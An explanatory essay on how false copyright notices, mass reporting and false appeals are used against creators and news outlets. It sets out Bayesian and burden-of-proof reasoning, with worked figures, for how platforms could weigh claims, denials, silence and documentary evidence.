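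In July 2026, Meta promised the Delhi High Court (2026) that it would not remove a creator's videos over copyright strikes before the next hearing, and that it would restore deleted ones once he supplied their addresses. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta’s copyright protection tool but not creators?* reports that in a later case, the judge said "some loopholes" had come to light and ordered Meta to restore a creator's content if he could show it was his. By September, Meta had restored two videos by the comedian Pulkit Mani, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons On Stand-Up Comedian Pulkit Mani's Suit* (2026). These steps protect the creators while their cases continue, but they don't establish who filed the strikes or why.

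A demand for money doesn't prove that a complaint is false. Meta suspended the Instagram account of the magazine Harper's Bazaar after copyright strikes by Backgrid, a company that wanted payment for its photographs. The magazine's lawyer told an Indian court that Backgrid was demanding "extortionist prices" to withdraw the strikes, and that only three of nearly 7,000 posts had infringed. The court replied that the magazine couldn't claim complete innocence, LawStreet Journal reports.

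### People who want a news story to disappear

A businessman who dislikes an article about his bribery trial could sue the newspaper for defamation, but then he would have to argue about whether the article is true. A copyright complaint avoids that question and can get the article removed from Google's search results without the newspaper hearing about it.

Shreya Tewari studied senders who publish backdated copies of real articles and then accuse the originals of copying them. At Lumen, a Harvard project that collects removal requests, she found nearly 34,000 apparently abusive notices from 30 such senders. They targeted 550 domain names, mostly news sites, over articles that generally accused the same set of people of corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). Tewari's count leaves out frauds that used other techniques.

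Some companies file false complaints for clients and sell the service as "reputation management". Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* reviewed 78 cases in which one of them, the Spanish firm Eliminalia, had targeted articles. Half concerned business or financial corruption, and many of those had led to a sentence in court, so some clients were paying to hide things that courts had already established.

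Google can reverse such removals once somebody shows it the pattern. It restored 52,000 links after the *Wall Street Journal* shared the results of a 2020 investigation, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*. But an individual publisher usually sees, at most, the notice against its own article.

In 2026, Google removed two articles from its search results after receiving copyright notices against Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism. Both articles criticized Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. The filer of the first notice, using the name "US Hub", claimed that Press Gazette had copied an article from The Verge word for word, although the two articles were different. The filer has not been publicly identified, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). Clickout Media had an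 interest in the removal, but that isn't evidence that it sent the notice.

The second notice came in June from an entity called DRF Corporation, or from someone using its name. It claimed that the article copied a Reddit post, but the post was about a different subject. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that the article vanished from Google's results immediately. Google restored both articles after a few days. It had not told Press Gazette about either removal, and the publication heard about them from people who work in search marketing.

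DRF Corporation has filed more than 10,000 requests with Google. That figure doesn't show how many were false or how many succeeded. The request against Press Gazette was easy to disprove, since anyone who read the article and the Reddit post could see that they didn't match. A language model could make this comparison with little compute. It would do less well on the notices Tewari found, because those texts match and the lie is about which came first.

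An absurd notice may come from careless automation rather than a lie. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) reports that, after a notice targeted one of the group's own articles, it found 180 notices with the same wording, all from "Media Corporation" companies that appeared not to exist, which suggests deliberate deception. In contrast, when Lumen found local news stories listed in unrelated takedown requests, it suspected an automated system that ran without regard for collateral damage, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024). Both kinds of notice take readers away from the publisher, but only a filer who lied deserves a penalty for lying.

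The person who files a complaint may not know who wants the story removed. In summer 2026, YouTube took down the channel of Monitori, a news outlet in Georgia, over three videos. One of them showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. A reporter posed as a customer and wrote to one of the claimants, who confirmed that he had terminated the channel. He said he worked from India and his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. He said he didn't know who the client was because another vendor had passed him the job. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) reports that YouTube later restored the channel.

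Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe, also temporarily lost its Instagram page. One of the complaints concerned a post about a presidential decree on elections, and the person claiming to own the post was a gamer in Pakistan. A political motive seems likely in both cases, but the complaints don't reveal it. An adjudicator who investigated only the claimant would find a man in India or a gamer in Pakistan with no apparent stake in the story.

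Rules against repeat infringers make these attacks more effective, because the number of complaints can matter more than whether any of them is true. Mike Burgersburg, who wrote a blog critical of cryptocurrency, received several false notices from a company that had copied his articles. He missed the deadline to refute them and temporarily lost the entire blog in July 2022, according to a page hosted by York University.

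### Mass reporting

A user report takes a few seconds, even less effort than a copyright notice, and the target usually doesn't learn who sent it. In mass reporting, a group of people or one operator with many accounts exploits this by sending many complaints about one target.

*The Insta-mafia*, Kayser-Bril's investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, followed two groups around the end of 2020. The first was a few dozen teenagers who seemed to live mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. They used simple software to report Instagram accounts hundreds of times for spam, impersonation or self-harm. A 16-year-old member said he then took over the suspended accounts and sold them for $20 to $50 each. One target was a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers, whose account disappeared two days after she spoke to AlgorithmWatch.

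The other group worked from Pakistan and sold its reporting tool for $10. AlgorithmWatch identified about 400 targets in 40 countries, including Ahmadi Muslims (a religious minority), Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates for LGBTQ+ people. The group mostly reported their accounts as fake or for religious hatred. It benefited once a target stopped posting, without needing to resell the account.

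In April 2022, Meta said it had removed a political network of about 200 accounts run from Russia. Its operators had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for hate speech, bullying and being inauthentic. They filed hundreds of complaints against their targets, and in some cases thousands. Two hundred accounts is a small number by Facebook's standards, so an effective campaign doesn't need a large group. This is only one network that Meta detected and chose to announce, so it doesn't show how common such networks are.

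Harassers may file false complaints only to drive the target off the platform. A woman in Berlin told AlgorithmWatch that she gave up social media after repeated abuse, including false reports. Trista Hendren, who publishes feminist books in Norway, had been a target for eight years. She said that Facebook's official procedures never helped and that only personal contacts at the company got her posts or accounts back.

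For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had been mass-reported. The attacks left them with few ways to get support and restricted their access to help from the platform. Such interviews are good evidence of how an attack affects someone, but they can't show how many people are attacked.

AlgorithmWatch surveyed 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, and 21 said the platform had blocked or suspended them. The sample wasn't representative, and some of the 21 may have broken the rules. A better estimate of false reporting would need the platforms' records of who reported whom and an independent check of whether the reports were true.

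### Respondents who lie

Lying respondents are much less well documented than lying complainants, but they are not necessarily rarer. A newspaper that loses an article to a false complaint will investigate and publish what it finds. Someone who gets a pirated film restored with a false counter-notice has good reason to keep quiet, and a claimant who can't afford to sue may give up.

People who file false counter-notices exploit the fact that few claimants are willing to pay to go to court. Having to give an address and swear an oath will deter many people, but someone prepared to lie about the copyright may also lie about the address.

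No platform appears to publish the share of counter-notices that contain a lie. YouTube refused about three-quarters of those it received in late 2023, but it was judging whether uploaders had explained their rights clearly. It could therefore have refused an honest teenager who explained them badly and accepted a practised liar who explained them well.

An invented licence is hard to detect for the same reason as a false ownership claim. In its lawsuit against the T-shirt sellers, Google told the court that it has to rely on claimants because platforms usually don't know whether a user has a licence from the rightsholder. The same lack of knowledge helps respondents who invent a licence. No published figure shows how often this happens.

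False appeals are slightly better documented. The 16-year-old who spoke to AlgorithmWatch said that after getting an account suspended, he would write to Facebook claiming to be the account's rightful owner and pass an identity check that seemed to be automated. Facebook would then reactivate the account and hand it to him. So he lied first as a claimant and then as a respondent. If his story is accurate, Facebook might have counted the theft as a successful appeal in its statistics.

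False claims of consent to intimate images can be harder to expose, because the respondent may have a signed contract. In January 2020, a San Diego judge awarded nearly $13 million to 22 women who had sued the pornography website GirlsDoPorn. The women had signed contracts, but the judge found that the site's operators had used fraud to get them to take part, including false promises that the videos would not appear online. A platform that asked for proof of consent would have received a genuine signed contract. Nobody seems to have measured how often uploaders lie about consent, either.

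Harassers can claim that somebody else used the account, that the messages were a joke between friends, or that the screenshots are fake. Each of these claims is sometimes true. For example, hackers had seized Athenia Rodney's accounts. People who were rightly banned can also blame mass reporting, which is more believable because real mass-reporting campaigns exist. Measuring false denials would require a sample of disputes in which the truth later came out some other way, such as through a confession or a criminal trial. Reversal rates can't measure them because appeals can be decided wrongly.

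In one case ProPublica reported, both the accusation and the denial are hard to judge. Meta banned Joey Hickson, who ran Instagram accounts with tens of millions of followers, accusing him of selling account reactivation, verification and fake engagement. OBN then boasted of framing Hickson with fabricated accusations and asked for $15,000 to reverse the ban. Hickson denies breaking Meta's rules but said he had paid OBN to help people get usernames and verified accounts. Meta maintains that the ban was correct. OBN may have invented the story to get the money. Even if OBN did fabricate evidence, Hickson could still have done some of what Meta accused him of.

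## How to weigh one side's word against the other's

Joey Hickson denied breaking Meta's rules. An innocent person would have done the same, and so would many guilty people. A denial helps an adjudicator only if innocent people make it more often than guilty people do. Platforms rarely know these rates, but an example with invented ones shows how much a denial can help and how liars can make it useless.

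### The odds that a complaint is true

If a complaint is three times as likely to be true as untrue, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability that it is true is 75%. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating such odds on new evidence. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies to court cases, the rule for a respondent's reply is

*P*(true | reply) / *P*(untrue | reply) = [*P*(reply | true) / *P*(reply | untrue)] × [*P*(true) / *P*(untrue)].

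The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the complaint is true after the respondent has replied. The last bracket is the odds before the reply, which an adjudicator can estimate from earlier complaints of the same kind. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reply if the complaint is true divided by its probability if the complaint is untrue. A ratio above 1 supports the claimant, a ratio below 1 supports the respondent, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Untrue complaints include both lies and honest mistakes, since the respondent broke no rule in either case.

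Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints, of which 6% are untrue. Wrongly accused respondents reply 40% of the time, and guilty ones 8%. Each reply is a denial with nothing attached.

| | Respondent replies | Respondent stays silent | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint is true | 752 | 8,648 | 9,400 |
| Complaint is untrue | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Share that are true | 76% | 96% | 94% |

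The formula gives the same answer. The odds start at 94 to 6, or about 15.7 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a reply is 8% divided by 40%, or 0.2. Multiplying them gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, which is a probability of 76%.

So although innocent respondents are five times as likely to reply, guilty ones send about three-quarters of the replies because there are so many more of them. A respondent who replies has only a 24% chance of being innocent. An adjudicator who remembers only that 8% of guilty respondents reply might wrongly put that chance at 92%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, though here it would help the accused.

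The result also depends on the kind of complaint. The 6% is invented, but YouTube suspected that a similar share of requests sent through its public copyright webform in 2025 falsely claimed ownership. Google's *Transparency Report* put the rate of attempted abuse in the webform at ten times the rate in copyright tools with limited access. If only 0.6% of complaints were untrue, a complaint would still be 97% likely to be true after the same denial. A platform that uses one average for all complaints will therefore trust some claimants too much and others too little.

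The reply rates matter just as much, and platforms would have to estimate them from cases where the truth came out later. If innocent respondents reply 20% of the time instead of 40%, a reply leaves the complaint 86% likely to be true instead of 76%. If they reply 60% of the time, it is 68% likely to be true. An adjudicator that reports 76% without mentioning this range overstates its certainty.

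### How sure is sure enough

Whether 76% is enough to remove a post depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the complaint is true, C_removal the cost of a wrongful removal and C_refusal the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_removal. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *p* × C_refusal. Removing is cheaper when

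(1 − *p*) × C_removal < *p* × C_refusal,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_removal / (C_removal + C_refusal).

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the platform should remove any post that is more than 50% likely to break the rules. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it is four times as bad, to 80%. A post that is 76% likely to break the rules should therefore be removed under the 75% threshold but left up under the 80% one.

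Counting the mistakes gives the same result. Removing all 992 posts whose owners replied would mean 240 wrongful removals, and leaving them up would mean 752 wrongful refusals. If one wrongful removal counts as three wrongful refusals, the 240 removals equal 720 refusals, so removing the posts is slightly better. If it counts as four, they equal 960, and leaving the posts up is clearly better.

Nobody can precisely measure the harm from each kind of mistake, but the formula still shows that high stakes alone are no reason to demand more proof. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change which side is heavier. If an account is worth a fortune to whichever baker really owns it, a mistake in either direction loses the owner that fortune, so the threshold stays the same.

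The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula counts. US copyright law makes removal the safer choice for a platform, so a platform that counts only its own legal costs would set C_removal close to zero. Its threshold would then be close to zero too, and it would take down almost anything. To protect respondents, a platform has to count the harm they suffer as well.

Many complaints also have several parts that must all be true. A photographer's complaint about the baker's wedding video is valid only if the photographer owns the pictures and nobody authorised their use. If each part is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. Legal scholars have long argued about whether someone who proves each part separately should win. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) proposes comparing the probabilities of the competing accounts instead of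 requiring the claimant's account to be more than 50% likely.

Accepting the most likely story could be a reasonable way to choose a winner in court, but it would be risky for the bakery account. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the baker owns the business, a 30% chance that the account holder does and a 30% chance that both are impostors. The baker's story is the most likely of the three, but giving the baker the account would be a mistake 60% of the time.

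### Statements that cost nothing

In the example, a reply is useful because few guilty respondents send one. If the platform starts leaving posts up whenever someone replies, guilty respondents will notice and reply more often. Suppose 30% of them reply, while innocent respondents behave as before. The platform now receives 3,060 replies, 2,820 of them from guilty respondents, so a complaint that receives a reply is about 92% likely to be true.

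If the two kinds of error are weighted 4 to 1, the platform should now remove all these posts, including those of the 240 innocent people who replied, although they did exactly what they did before. If guilty respondents reply 40% of the time, the same rate as innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reply leaves the probability at 94%.

Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to verify "cheap talk". In the classic model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), one person knows something and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message can be more informative when the two want more similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a fully honest exchange is possible if their interests are identical, but the message conveys nothing useful if their interests are directly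 opposed.

An innocent respondent and a fair adjudicator both want the truth to come out. A guilty respondent wants the post to stay up anyway and can copy whatever an innocent one writes. A statement that a liar can make without effort or risk therefore loses its value as evidence once liars adapt. This applies to the wording of a reply as well as to the decision to send one. If adjudicators favour calm, detailed denials, liars will send them, and a chatbot can write one in seconds.

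Liars may even reply more often than innocent people. If professional scammers answer 90% of complaints and innocent people still answer only 40%, a reply becomes evidence of guilt and raises the probability of guilt in the example to 97%. A model trained on past cases might learn this pattern, and then innocent people would do better by saying nothing. No sensible procedure should penalize innocent people for replying, even if the statistics behind it are accurate.

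Claimants' statements have the same weakness. The 94% figure covers people who complain under the current rules, and it will fall if false complaints start to benefit the people who make them. But some claimants' interests are close to the platform's. For example, a brand that has reported 40 shops and expects the platform to check only five this week has good reason to name the five worst.

In practice, though, lying usually has some cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free lying and impossible lying as two ends of a range. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) modelled a case in between, where two parties dispute how much one owes the other and bigger distortions of the evidence cost more. Parties who testify in their model usually exaggerate, but the arbiter knows what exaggeration costs, so it works out how much to expect and still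 arrives at the right amount.

A platform would struggle to make that correction, because a ban seller with ready-made forgeries can lie far more easily than a teenager with a new account, and the adjudicator doesn't know which of them it is dealing with. More practical options are to discourage lying with deposits and penalties, or to ask for documents that the adjudicator can check. An unsupported denial can still help with the checking. "We signed the lease together in 2019" proves nothing by itself, but the adjudicator can use it to identify which lease to ask for.

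### What silence means

If people can hide evidence but can't fake it, their silence can be very informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

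Suppose a marketplace knows that every handbag seller has a supplier's invoice, and that nobody can forge one. Sellers with invoices from the brand will show them. The marketplace then knows that the remaining sellers have worse invoices, so those with invoices from an authorised wholesaler show theirs to avoid being mistaken for counterfeiters. This continues until only the sellers with the worst invoices have any reason to withhold them.

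Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. An appeal form that accepts only three attachments creates a similar situation. The adjudicator should expect the respondent's three best documents, not a typical sample.

Milgrom acknowledged that the main result depends on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Platforms can't verify that, because they can't distinguish a respondent who is hiding an invoice from an honest one who lost it or never had one. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, showed that the argument for full disclosure loses its force when the arbitrator can't verify what the parties know.

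In the illustrative example, silence is only weak evidence of guilt. Guilty respondents stay silent 92% of the time and innocent ones 60%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, and silence raises the probability that the complaint is true from 94% to 96%. If 95% of innocent respondents replied, the ratio would be about 18 and silence would be strong evidence of guilt. Real reply rates are far lower. In late 2023, according to Google, uploaders sent counter-notices in response to over 7% of the removal requests made through YouTube's public webform. Some of those who didn't send one were surely innocent but afraid of a strike.

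A claimant's silence can count for more than the other side's. Claimants chose to start the case and know it exists, so they have fewer innocent reasons to ignore a simple question about it. Some may still have one, such as a harassment victim who has stopped reading messages.

A respondent who replies but skips a specific question also reveals more than one who never replies. Someone who writes three paragraphs about a rival's jealousy but ignores a request for the original recording has clearly read the message, so the omission suggests that the recording doesn't exist, or at least that they don't have it.

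### Who has to prove it

A burden of proof determines how good the evidence must be and who loses if it falls short. Kaplow treats the burden as a design choice to be judged by its effects, though people often treat it as a principle of fairness that needs no further argument. A low burden deters more harmful behaviour, but it also deters harmless behaviour that might look bad to an adjudicator. On a platform, it might discourage both pirates and reviewers who use short clips lawfully.

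Raising the burden of proof doesn't always protect innocent people. Suppose a platform demands stronger proof of impersonation, and the chance that it removes a wrongly accused account falls from 10% to 8%. Impersonation becomes easier to get away with, so more people do it. Their victims file more complaints, some of which name the wrong account, and the number of honest accounts under suspicion rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Wrongful removals then rise from 100 to 120. These figures are invented, but Kaplow describes the same mechanism in law enforcement, where weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong person.

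Kaplow distinguishes punishing past acts from deciding what someone may do in future, such as whether to license a drug. For decisions about the future, the right threshold depends on the odds and on the harm from each mistake, much like the formula above. Taking down a post is mostly a decision about the future. Banning an account also punishes its owner and warns other people, so a platform has to consider how the threshold for bans will change people's behaviour.

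A platform also has to decide how to gather evidence. In an adversarial procedure the two sides present their cases, and in an inquisitorial one the arbitrator investigates. Shin (1998) found in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. This is because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the right side, which makes even an apparently inconclusive contest informative.

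*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) gives an example in which an injured person sues and the court sees only part of the evidence, which favours the victim by about 1.7 to 1. Each side may or may not have the rest. If the defendant has an 80% chance of having it and the victim 60%, the odds in the victim's favour rise to 3.1 to 1 when neither side produces it, because a defendant with helpful evidence would probably have shown it. If the victim is the one with the 80% chance, the odds drop to slightly below even and the victim loses.

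The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever is more likely to have the missing evidence. Suppose a photographer complains that a baker used a picture without permission. The photographer can't easily prove that nobody authorised the use, but a baker with a licence can produce it. The photographer is better placed to prove who took the picture. Within one dispute, the burden can therefore fall on the claimant for one question and on the respondent for another.

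What a platform can infer from a respondent's silence depends on how respondents expect it to rule. If they expect it to ignore thin complaints, they have no reason to answer them, so their silence isn't evidence against them and the platform is right to ignore the complaints. If they expect to lose by staying silent, those with good evidence will send it, and the platform is right to treat silence as suspicious and act. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Demougin and Fluet's solution is for the adjudicator to announce how it will rule if it receives nothing more. For example, a platform could write, "We will remove this video on Friday unless you send us the licence." This works only if the respondent gets the message and has time to answer it.

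Even given Shin's result, an adjudicator shouldn't rely only on evidence from the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more but an investigator is neutral. Emons and Fluet, in whose model the parties can falsify evidence at a cost, found that an arbiter who decides whom to hear does better when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal. Platforms also hold login records and upload dates that neither party can easily alter. An adjudicator should check these itself and ask the parties for contracts and other things that only they have.

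### Which side gets the benefit of the doubt

A platform could presume that the claimant is right unless the respondent proves otherwise. The best argument for this is that most complaints may well be true. In the illustrative example, acting on every complaint would cause 600 wrongful removals, and ignoring them all would cause 9,400 wrongful refusals. A wrongful removal is also easier to undo, because a platform can restore a post but can't make strangers forget an intimate picture. And a victim can't prove that she never consented, while someone who had consent to post a picture may have messages showing it.

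Presuming instead that the respondent is right protects people from anyone who can fill in a complaint form. The claimant chooses the target and the moment, and the respondent may be asleep when the complaint arrives. Presuming that claimants are right also changes who complains. If false complaints always succeed, their number in the example might rise from 600 to 2,400. Only 80% of complaints would then be true, down from 94%, and a platform that considers wrongly acting on a complaint four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one would no longer have good grounds to act without further evidence. Kaplow notes that demanding stronger evidence can make it harder for officials to persecute political opponents. It would also make it harder for people who sell bans or want to hide an embarrassing news story to misuse complaints.

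There is also something objectionable about removing a post merely because most complaints are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. A spectator picked at random probably sneaked in, yet most people feel that the organisers shouldn't win a lawsuit against that person on the statistic alone, which is the same whether or not that person paid.

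Demougin and Fluet argue that courts should start from even odds and ignore how often people like the defendant misbehave, because this gives people the strongest incentive to behave well. In the illustrative example, a moderator who started from even odds would put the probability that a complaint is true at 17% after a reply, and would decide for the respondent. But 752 of the 992 complaints that received a reply were true. Demougin and Fluet accept that their rule doesn't minimise actual errors, which a platform dealing with intimate pictures would find hard to accept.

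A presumption that varies with the harm alleged avoids treating a stolen song like a stolen identity. The cost ratios below are illustrative.

| Alleged harm | Cost of wrongful removal to cost of wrongful refusal | Remove if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate picture posted without consent | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Impostor collecting deposits from customers | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Unlicensed song in a video | 3 to 1 | 75% |
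| News article that copies another text | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The starting odds that a complaint is true also vary by the type of complaint. Although 94% of all complaints are true, the rate may be different for copyright complaints against articles about bribery trials.

Claimants can exploit a varying presumption because they decide what to allege. If the platform removes intimate pictures when a complaint has only a 20% probability of being true, someone who wants a news article gone will report it as an intimate picture. The platform should therefore apply the lower threshold only after confirming the visible part of the allegation. Although it can't see whether someone consented to a picture being posted, it can see whether the picture is intimate. The Dog Book's pictures of dogs would fail that test however many people reported them. With this safeguard, varying the presumption seems better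 than favouring the same side in every case. It works less well for allegations of harm that isn't visible in the post, such as a claim that an ordinary street photograph reveals someone's hiding place to a violent former partner.

### When nobody can tell

The cost formula always produces a decision, even if the adjudicator knows almost nothing. That is useful for deciding what happens to a post today, but people can mistake the decision for a finding about what happened. A probability of 50% may mean that both bakers have produced strong evidence, or that neither has produced any. A platform that rejects a complaint as "unfounded" for lack of proof has not shown that the complaint is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rumour that someone was in a bar is weak evidence that they were there, but it isn't strong evidence that they were somewhere else.

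An adjudicator should therefore be able to answer "cannot be determined" as well as "true" or "untrue". "Cannot be determined" fits when important evidence is missing, or when reasonable changes to the assumptions would reverse the decision. The reply in the illustrative example qualifies if one kind of error counts as four times as bad as the other, because the threshold is then 80%, which falls within the plausible range of 68% to 86%.

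The next step is to ask for any missing evidence that could change the result. Suppose the answer to one more question would have a likelihood ratio of 9 if it favours the claimant and one-ninth if it favours the respondent. Starting from 76%, the probability would move to about 97% or 26%, so the question is worth a few days' delay. A question wastes everyone's time if no possible answer would move the case across the threshold.

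If the evidence never arrives, the platform still has to do something with the post. It should follow the cost formula but choose a step it can undo. A mistaken permanent ban does far more harm than a mistaken temporary restriction, so the same 76% might be enough to restrict an account but far too low to delete it. In the bakery case, the platform could stop the account from taking deposits without giving either person control of its 40,000 followers.

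If the verdict is undetermined, the platform shouldn't penalise either side, whether with a strike for the respondent or a record of false complaints for the claimant. It should tell both what it couldn't establish and reopen the case if one of them finds the missing lease. It should also keep these cases out of any training data that labels complaints as true or false, because a model trained on them would learn the platform's defaults as if they were facts.

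Liars will also try to exploit this verdict. Creating confusion is enough for a guilty respondent if undetermined posts stay up, or for a false claimant if they come down. Lazy adjudicators may also use the verdict to avoid hard cases. A platform can limit this abuse by setting a deadline for new evidence and by ruling less favorably for a party who withholds evidence the platform knows they have. But if neither baker kept any records, even a careful investigation may end without an answer.

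## Checking identity, ownership and documents

Most disputes leave some records. In the bakery case, there might be a company registration, a lease, photographs of the shop's first day and a log of who opened the Instagram account. An adjudicator can check some of these without relying on either baker's word. But each record is evidence of something narrower than who owns the bakery, and a determined liar can forge several of them.

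### Who is filing

The easiest check is whether the claimant controls the email address on the form, which the platform tests by sending a link to click. A click proves that somebody reads the mailbox, but this is weak evidence of identity if they have only just opened it. Days after YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, the Georgian news outlet, Facebook took down its page over another false copyright claim. OCCRP reports that reporters searched public records for the name and email address in the Facebook complaint and found nothing.

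Names are even weaker evidence. The copyright notices against The Dog Book's pictures carried The Dog Book's own name. In 2026, a plaintiff calling himself Matthew Schneider sued several private file-sharing sites over three films. A Canadian filmmaker called Matthew A. Schneider, whom the film database IMDb credits with those films, then swore that he had made them with school friends and had nothing to do with the case. Van der Sar's *Private Torrent Tracker Lawsuit Takes Bizarre Turn* reports the plaintiff's reply that two filmmakers happen to share a name and to have made films with identical titles. An adjudicator who only looked up the plaintiff's name on IMDb would have found the three films credited to it.

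A government identity document is a stronger check because it ties the complaint to a person whom the platform can penalise later. Pushkar Raj Thakur, one of the Indian creators suing Meta, wants the Delhi High Court to make the company introduce such checks in Rights Manager, its copyright tool. But a harassment victim may not complain at all if she fears that her harasser will learn her name, so the platform would have to keep the document confidential. A liar may also get past the check, as the teenager who told AlgorithmWatch about stealing accounts said he did.

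Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show that the complaint is true. In one version of the bakery story, the claimant really is the baker but sold the business last year.

Many claimants file on somebody else's behalf, as a law firm does for a brand. The platform then has to check that the owner hired the agent. A signed letter of authority is weak evidence because the agent supplies it. Asking the owner is safer, provided the platform finds the contact details itself. One such message might have exposed the T-shirt complaint in Elon Musk's name. Google can't write to an owner about each of 600 million web addresses a year, but it could ask once about each agent and reuse the answer until the authority expires. The owner also needs to confirm which works and countries the authority covers, since an agent may represent a singer for one album in France and file complaints about everything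 she ever recorded.

### Registers, dates and original files

A public register helps because neither party runs it. It is often more useful for contradicting a story than for confirming one. The Irish company register showed that Media Nov Records was far younger than its website suggested, but it couldn't show who owned a recording. A copyright registration proves that somebody claimed the work on a certain date. The US Copyright Office generally accepts what applicants tell it about authorship and doesn't investigate who took a photograph. Registers can also be out of date, for example if the baker sold the business and nobody recorded the sale. They are also incomplete, because many honest claimants have never registered anything.

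Dates of first publication seem more useful, because an original must exist before its copy, but a post's date can be older than its current contents. According to RightsTech's *Copyright Scammers Weaponized Meta’s Rights Manager with Backdating Exploit* (2026), creators in the Indian lawsuits over Rights Manager allege that a flaw in Facebook's editing feature let scammers replace the contents of an old post while keeping its original date. The creators say this let scammers collect a stolen video's revenue and file strikes against its creator.

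According to Bar and Bench, the creators say Meta's automated system acted without properly examining the edit history or the order in which the videos appeared. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are right, Meta already had the evidence to reject the claims and could have checked it without taking either side's word.

Anyone who runs a website can put any date on a page. Waugh reports that in 2023 several people copied articles from Byline Times, a British investigative outlet, published the copies with earlier dates and then claimed that the originals were infringing. Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that setting up such sites was "almost trivial". A page's date therefore deserves about as much weight as an unsupported statement by the site's owner.

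A date from a third party, such as a web archive that saved the page, is more reliable than one supplied by either side. A saved copy shows that the page existed by that date, but the page may be older, and many pages have no saved copy. Publishing first doesn't prove authorship, since someone who steals an unreleased song can upload it before the singer does.

Original files are better evidence of authorship. The maker of a video usually has longer takes and a project file, which someone who copied the published version would lack. An adjudicator can ask for the ten seconds before the clip begins. This works badly when the parties once worked together, because both may have the same folder of photographs. A copier can also use generative AI to extend a clip or invent an outtake.

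Files often contain metadata, such as the camera model and the time of capture. Anybody can edit metadata with the right software, so it is more useful for catching a careless liar than for vindicating an honest person. Qurium's *The “Delete Negative Links” Industry* describes a copyright notice against Ojo Público, a Peruvian news outlet that had reported on alleged money laundering. Qurium traced the notice to a fabricated website, and used metadata left in the requests to trace the operation to a firm in India.

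### Account and message logs

The platform's own logs are usually the best evidence in an account dispute. For the bakery account, they could show which email address was used to open it, which phones have logged in and when somebody last changed the password. If the account holder has run the account from the same phone since the first day, the holder is probably not a stranger who copied some photographs last month.

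But the logs can't show whether that phone belonged to a founder or to an employee who handled the bakery's publicity. They record accounts and devices, so the platform has to infer who was using them. That inference was wrong in the case of Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted over material that hackers, not she, had posted. The Delhi High Court ordered Meta to give Neeraj Joshi, the other creator in the Rights Manager suits, subscriber information and IP logs that could help to identify the people behind the strikes. Those logs may not be enough, because an IP address identifies an internet connection and a liar can use somebody else's.

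If the bakers discussed a sale in Instagram messages that Meta can read, Meta can check the conversation directly and ignore both sides' screenshots. It would then know what they wrote, though they may have agreed to something different on the phone.

### Why a correct match doesn't prove ownership

A fingerprint match shows that two recordings sound alike. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, reports a test of how much such a match reveals about who has the right to claim a video. The researchers privately uploaded 15,740 videos to YouTube, each with music over a blank screen, and recorded which ones YouTube's Content ID claimed, on whose behalf and for which countries.

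In a sample of 4,000 clips of copyrighted recordings taken from Spotify, Content ID claimed 2,186 and named the right work in 97.9% of those claims. It missed the other 45% of the clips. Among tracks of average popularity, it claimed about 90% of those from the three major record labels and 58% of those from independent labels. The gap probably exists because Content ID can only match music that somebody has added to its database. Some small labels can't get access, and others may have decided access isn't worth the fee.

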